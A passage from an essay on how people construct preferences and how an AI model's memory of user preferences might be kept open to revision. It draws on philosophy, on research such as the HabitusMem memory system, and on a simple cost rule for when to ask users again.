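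Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, argues that Moran's account faces circularity or an endless regress when it explains beliefs formed by deliberation, and that it seems inadequate for other beliefs. Tastes raise a similar problem, because a person who dislikes lentils can't come to enjoy them just by thinking about it. The distinction is most useful for questions such as whether to cook less meat, where a person can settle what they want by weighing reasons.

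The philosopher Charles Taylor adds that describing an attitude can alter it. In *What is human agency?*, he builds on Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their own desires, as when Alice wants not to want fast food. Taylor thinks that how someone describes her motives partly makes them what they are. If Alice stops seeing her diet as a matter of self-respect and starts seeing it as a trade of pleasure now for pleasure later, her struggle is different, even if she eats the same meals. Unlike Bem's theory of self-perception, Taylor's view is not a claim about cause and effect.

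If Taylor is right, accepting a summary of an attitude can change the attitude, so we can't always check the summary against something that stayed the same. A description can still be false. Taylor allows that people can deceive themselves, and the host is still wrong about her past however she describes her present taste. His point applies more to caring about animals than to enjoying a flavour.

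Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) explains why it is hard to judge the listener by what she wanted before. Callard describes people who try to acquire a value they can't yet fully appreciate. A student may take a music class because she suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. Before the class she can't properly assess the goal, and afterward she will naturally approve of it, so neither judgment is enough on its own. Callard looks at the work the student does in between, which is guided by the student's sense that her understanding is incomplete.

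On this account, it matters how the listener came to love jazz. She aspired to the taste if she kept returning to difficult albums to find out what others heard in them, but drifted into it if the service played jazz while she answered emails. The host didn't aspire to anything, because she thought she already preferred vegetarian food. A record could leave more room for aspiration by storing "wants to learn to cook without meat", which describes an aim she can pursue or abandon rather than a trait she supposedly has.

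### A building code for preferences

If people often construct preferences, perhaps we should inspect how they construct them. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the person asking helps to build values as well as uncover existing ones. They propose a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding faults in the process, and say it should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. An assistant predicting what the host will order on a tired Friday should perhaps ask her on one. If she wants help deciding how to eat this year, it should ask when she has time to consider the alternatives.

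A code of this kind can be used to judge the host's note without judging her choice of dinner. The note is faulty because it omits the friend, and it would be faulty even if she had always preferred stew. The remedy is to correct the note, tell her where it came from and suggest chicken as well. Nobody needs to talk her out of a meal she enjoys. The listener's profile passes if the service presents jazz as a suggestion and keeps offering other music. But somebody still has to make value judgments about what counts as a fault, and a person can form a harmful preference even through a careful process.

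### Keeping a record open to revision

A design standard for preference records might require designers to store the context of each entry, mark guesses, let entries expire, ask before showing an old answer, and give priority to the current request. The evidence is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

**The record should store the question, date and context.** *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats memory as a set of revisable beliefs about the user. The system keeps the original conversations, and a language model writes new notes from them for each request. Each note includes a claim, the evidence for it, where it applies, and whether it is active, replaced by a newer preference, or retracted by the user. A note about the host could cite her message about her friend and say that the preference applies only to the visit. The model should then leave the note out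 when she asks about Tuesday.

The researchers tested the design on 5,000 multiple-choice questions that depended on a user's history. With HabitusMem's notes, one of two answering models got 53.7% of them right, compared with 48.9% with the best competing memory system and 56.9% with the full history. Most of the benefit came from choosing notes that suited the user's request. Hiding the request from the model that wrote the notes lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, while removing the evidence, scope and status labels, in both training and use, lowered it by only 1.3 points.

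Labels helped more in small tests that depended on them. In one, a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the question was about an evening alone. The same answering model got all ten cases right with labelled notes and seven with plain ones, but a second model got only two right with the labels. In another test, which resembled the host's mistake, users bought something as a gift and then asked what to get for themselves. All ten notes recorded the gift, yet the models gave the expected answer in at most one of the ten cases. But the users had also said they liked the item, so recommending it was not clearly wrong. These were all benchmark tests, and they don't show whether better labels change what human users come to prefer.

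**Marking inferred entries.** A label such as "guessed from your requests" would tell the host that she never stated the preference. *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts* (Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 368 people, who strongly wanted to see what social media services had inferred about them and said they would correct errors. They did not strongly believe that such profiles could shape how they saw themselves, but Engelmann and colleagues warn that showing people a profile could have this effect. The advertising experiments suggest that a label that mentions the person's own behaviour may make a guess more persuasive. There is no direct evidence on whether marking an entry as a guess makes users less likely to adopt it.

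Entries in the record should be able to expire. In the job experiments, shifted ratings mostly faded within a week, which supports reviewing notes made during a decision. But the holiday choices still affected people's ratings years later, which counts against a single expiry date for everything, and an allergy should not expire at all. Deleting an entry can also remove useful information. In one HabitusMem example, a user had withdrawn a preference for modernist architecture, and the record of the withdrawal helped the model recognise and reject three suggestions that relied on the old preference. An expired entry could likewise remain as history without guiding suggestions. How expiry affects people's preferences is still an open question.

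**Asking again before showing the old answer** has the best experimental support of these measures, but only for ratings. In those experiments, no display that researchers tried fully removed the influence of a visible prediction. Asking first also lets the system find out whether a user has changed her mind, and it fits Moran's view because she can decide what she prefers before she sees evidence of her preference. Nobody appears to have tested this order with written summaries.

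**One measure is to let the current request prevail over the record.** HabitusMem's accuracy fell sharply when its note-writer couldn't see the request, which supports using the request to choose which notes apply. But a model may not follow the notes even when the right ones are chosen. In all ten test cases where users had asked the system to forget a preference, the notes recorded this, but one model complied in only one case and the other in two. The measure also doesn't help when a request is as open as the host's question about Tuesday.

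### The costs of asking again

Asking people repeatedly would catch some outdated entries, but it takes time and can introduce errors. An assistant might ask only when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the entry is wrong, L is the cost of acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the host's note is wrong, and answering a question takes her five seconds. If a bad dinner suggestion wastes ten seconds, the expected loss is three seconds, so the assistant should simply suggest stew and chicken together. If it is about to order a vegetable box that would take her twenty minutes to cancel, the expected loss is six minutes and it should ask.

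This rule assumes that her new answer would be correct. When people judged the same pairs of AI answers twice, about a third of their choices changed, as would happen if they had stable preferences but made a mistake 20% of the time. On that assumption, asking three times and taking the majority would reduce the chance of error to

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10%, at three times the effort. If people had no settled preference to begin with, the majority would only record which answer they happened to construct most often.

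Questions can also affect the person who answers them, as when giving reasons left students less happy with their posters. Users may also not want to maintain a record. The people in Engelmann and colleagues' survey showed no clear motivation to manage their profiles, and few users in the MovieLens trial edited their summaries. Asking a short question when a decision depends on the answer would probably work better than regularly asking users to review every entry.

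Alice's rule is the exception to letting the current request prevail, because she wrote it to override such requests. The rule is useless if the assistant always obeys her latest message, but if the assistant never does, she can't change her mind when her health improves. She could settle this when she writes the rule, for example by requiring that she ask to cancel it on two separate days. The assistant would then follow a procedure she had chosen, and a craving on one Friday evening would not be enough to undo the rule.
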